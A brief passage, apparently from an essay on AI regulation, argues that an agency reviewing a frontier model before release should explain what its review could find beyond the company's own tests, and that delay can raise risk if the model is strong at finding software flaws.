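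Nobody knows the values of *p* and *d* for a frontier model, and someone who imagines a large enough disaster can make any delay look worthwhile. The agency should therefore have to explain what its review might find that the company's own tests missed. Delay can also add to the danger. If the new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a three-month delay leaves people defending software with weaker tools, and someone else may release a similar model in the meantime.
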